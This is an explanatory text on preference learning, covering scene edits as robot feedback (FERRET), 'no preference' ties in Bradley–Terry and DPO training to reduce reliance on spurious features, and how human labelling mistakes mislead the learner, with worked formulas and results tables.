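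The method, FERRET, learns a feature from these edits in the same way as from ordinary feature traces. Its relational model describes each object by its type, attributes (such as whether it is open or hot) and position relative to the robot's hand. Moving the laptop 10 cm to the right therefore changes the relative position in the same way as moving the hand 10 cm to the left, so the model can learn from either. The model scores each object separately and combines the scores with a soft maximum, which is close to the highest score when one object scores much higher than the others.

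The researchers also tried graph models, which learn relations between objects and can represent an open cup next to a laptop. They compared both designs with FERL, the original feature-trace network.

In the main test, a cup stood beside the laptop, but only the laptop mattered. When trained on traces of the robot's movement, every model learned high values around the place where both objects had been. The relational model learned a feature close to the true one when trained on traces in which the laptop moved away while the robot's movement stayed the same. With these same traces, the graph models learned high values over too wide an area, and FERL failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

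In another test, the robot was supposed to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one, so the preference depended on an attribute of the cup. The researchers guided the robot with each cup and marked the closed-cup traces "no preference", which trained the models to give every state in the trace the same value. The graph models reached almost zero error for the closed cup. FERL, which receives no information about attributes, learned the same feature for both cups.

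This is early evidence. The researchers generated the traces themselves, used five random seeds for each number of traces, and left a user study to future work. They measured the accuracy of the learned feature, not the behaviour of a robot that used it. They also specified the object types and attributes by hand. People can't use scene edits to express a preference about the movement itself, such as its speed, so they would still need to correct the robot directly.

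### Labelling two options equally good

The "no preference" label can also apply to a pair of options. Suppose the person sees a red box and a blue box of the same size and doesn't mind which one the robot picks. The robot can add this tie to its data twice, once with each box as the winner. The average loss for the two copies is

−½[log σ(θ_C) + log σ(−θ_C)],

which is lowest when θ_C is 0. If θ_C is currently 1, the copy in which red wins pushes the weight up with a strength of 0.27, and the copy in which blue wins pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. The robot was more wrong about the second copy, so that copy has more effect. On average, the weight goes down until it reaches zero. The size weight doesn't change directly, because the boxes have the same size.

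If the ordinary comparisons fix only the sum θ_S + θ_C = k, a single tie is in principle enough to determine both values. Adding it gives θ_S = k and θ_C = 0, which fits all the data as well as possible.

Ties are less effective when the irrelevant feature helps to predict the person's answers. Suppose red boxes are usually sturdier, and the robot can't detect sturdiness. In 90% of comparisons, the large box is red and the person picks it 83% of the time. In the other 10%, the large box is blue and the person picks it half the time. The robot learns a weight of 0.80 for both size and redness. If it then receives as many ties as comparisons, each between a red box and a blue box of the same size, the weights become 1.24 for size and 0.19 for redness. The ties greatly reduce the robot's reliance on colour but don't remove it, because colour still helps to predict the person's answers in the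 ordinary comparisons.

### Tie training for language models

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse this technique for language models and call it tie training. Their models learn by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the model's own probabilities instead of training a separate reward.

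They prove that DPO generally gives some weight to irrelevant features even with unlimited data. However, their formula gives an irrelevant feature zero weight if it adds nothing to the prediction once the relevant features are known. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a few large blue boxes were enough to reveal the correct weights, because redness added nothing there. Redness does add something when red boxes are sturdier.

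They also derive a limit on how much of the irrelevant weight can remain. If all the irrelevant features vary equally, the remaining fraction is at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s),

where α is the share of ordinary comparisons in the data, and λ and s are the average squared differences in an irrelevant feature in the ordinary comparisons and the ties. With 30% ties and s five times as large as λ, at most 32% of the weight remains.

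The proofs assume that the model's scores are linear in a fixed set of features, that score differences are small, and that people's preferences don't depend on the irrelevant features. The two options in a tie must also match on every relevant feature. Language models don't satisfy these conditions exactly, so Moya and colleagues tested the idea on a small one, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

The model had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating were among the details that determined which was better, but in training, irrelevant details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby tracked quality almost perfectly. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post on the same research, also reports results for ties between hotels with similar irrelevant details:

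| Training data | Accuracy, correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties, small differences in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties, large differences in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties saw more data, which might explain some of the improvement but not the difference between the two kinds of tie, since both added the same amount. In a separate experiment with a simpler network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed at about 25% when the number of ordinary preferences increased from 2,000 to 128,000, but reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

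### Objections to tie training

Tie training only changes the dataset so that the correlation is weaker, but it can do this without anyone identifying the irrelevant feature. As noted in the forum post, a tie reduces the weight on any irrelevant feature that differs between the two options. By contrast, someone has to know what the misleading feature is to build a comparison in which the better option has less of it. Too many such comparisons can also make the weight negative, so that the model penalizes the feature.

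A related method, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), always labels ties against the usual correlation, so that the average difference in style across the dataset is zero. According to its appendix, this doesn't remove the influence of style when style and factual accuracy are correlated.

A more serious objection is that judges may call two answers tied because both look good, even though one is wrong. Careful checking can produce ties that make a model rely less on whatever impresses a hasty judge, but it can't correct mistakes that careful judges also make.

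Ties also differ in value. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both options equally. Some ties can increase the overall influence of irrelevant features. Suppose a robot gives redness a weight of 1 and shininess −0.5, and red boxes are usually shiny. The two errors partly cancel. A tie between a shiny and a dull box of the same colour pushes the shininess weight towards zero, so it cancels less of the error from redness.

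Their simplest remedy is to choose the ties that the current model scores most unequally. On a hotel task with the correlations reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. Another task was to choose the safer of two answers, and in training the safer one usually contained more emojis. Accuracy there was 68.4% with chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones. The researchers made the ties by altering details they knew to be irrelevant. Building reliable ties from natural data remains an open problem. None of these experiments involved a robot.

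### When the person makes a mistake

Ties require the least explanation from the person, but an error in any of these kinds of feedback can teach the robot to ignore a relevant feature.

| Feedback | What the person needs to know | Likely result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Why they preferred one option | The robot gives weight to the wrong feature |
| Scene edit | Which object to move, and how far | The robot learns to avoid the wrong object |
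| Tie | That they don't mind which option they get | The robot gives too little weight to a feature they overlooked |

A wrong reason can mislead the robot more than no reason at all. If the person chose the large red box for its size but says "because it's red", Peng's method swaps the sizes and adds a pair in which a small red box beats a large blue one. The weights become θ_S = 0 and θ_C = k, whereas without a reason the robot would have split the weight equally. An incomplete reason causes a similar problem, because the robot treats whatever the person forgot to mention as irrelevant. To reduce this error, Peng and colleagues swap only the values that appear in the pair, which assumes that the feature is irrelevant in that comparison but not necessarily in general.

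Scene edits can mislead the robot if the person moves something for another reason. They might move the fruit bowl just to reach the laptop, and the robot could then learn to avoid fruit bowls. Edits are informative because the robot's movement stays the same, but this also makes the error harder to correct, since the movement can't provide another explanation. If the person moves the bowl and the laptop together, the edit doesn't separate their effects.

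A mistaken tie weakens a relevant feature without reversing it. Suppose the true weight on size is 2, so a person who looks carefully picks the larger of two boxes 88% of the time. If they overlook the difference and report a tie in one comparison out of ten, the robot learns a weight of 1.68. If they do this in half the comparisons, it learns 0.80. The robot still prefers larger boxes, but a small preference for something else could outweigh size. In the coffee example, a person who can't see a 1 cm difference in clearance on a screen might report many mistaken ties, and the robot would become less careful around the laptop.
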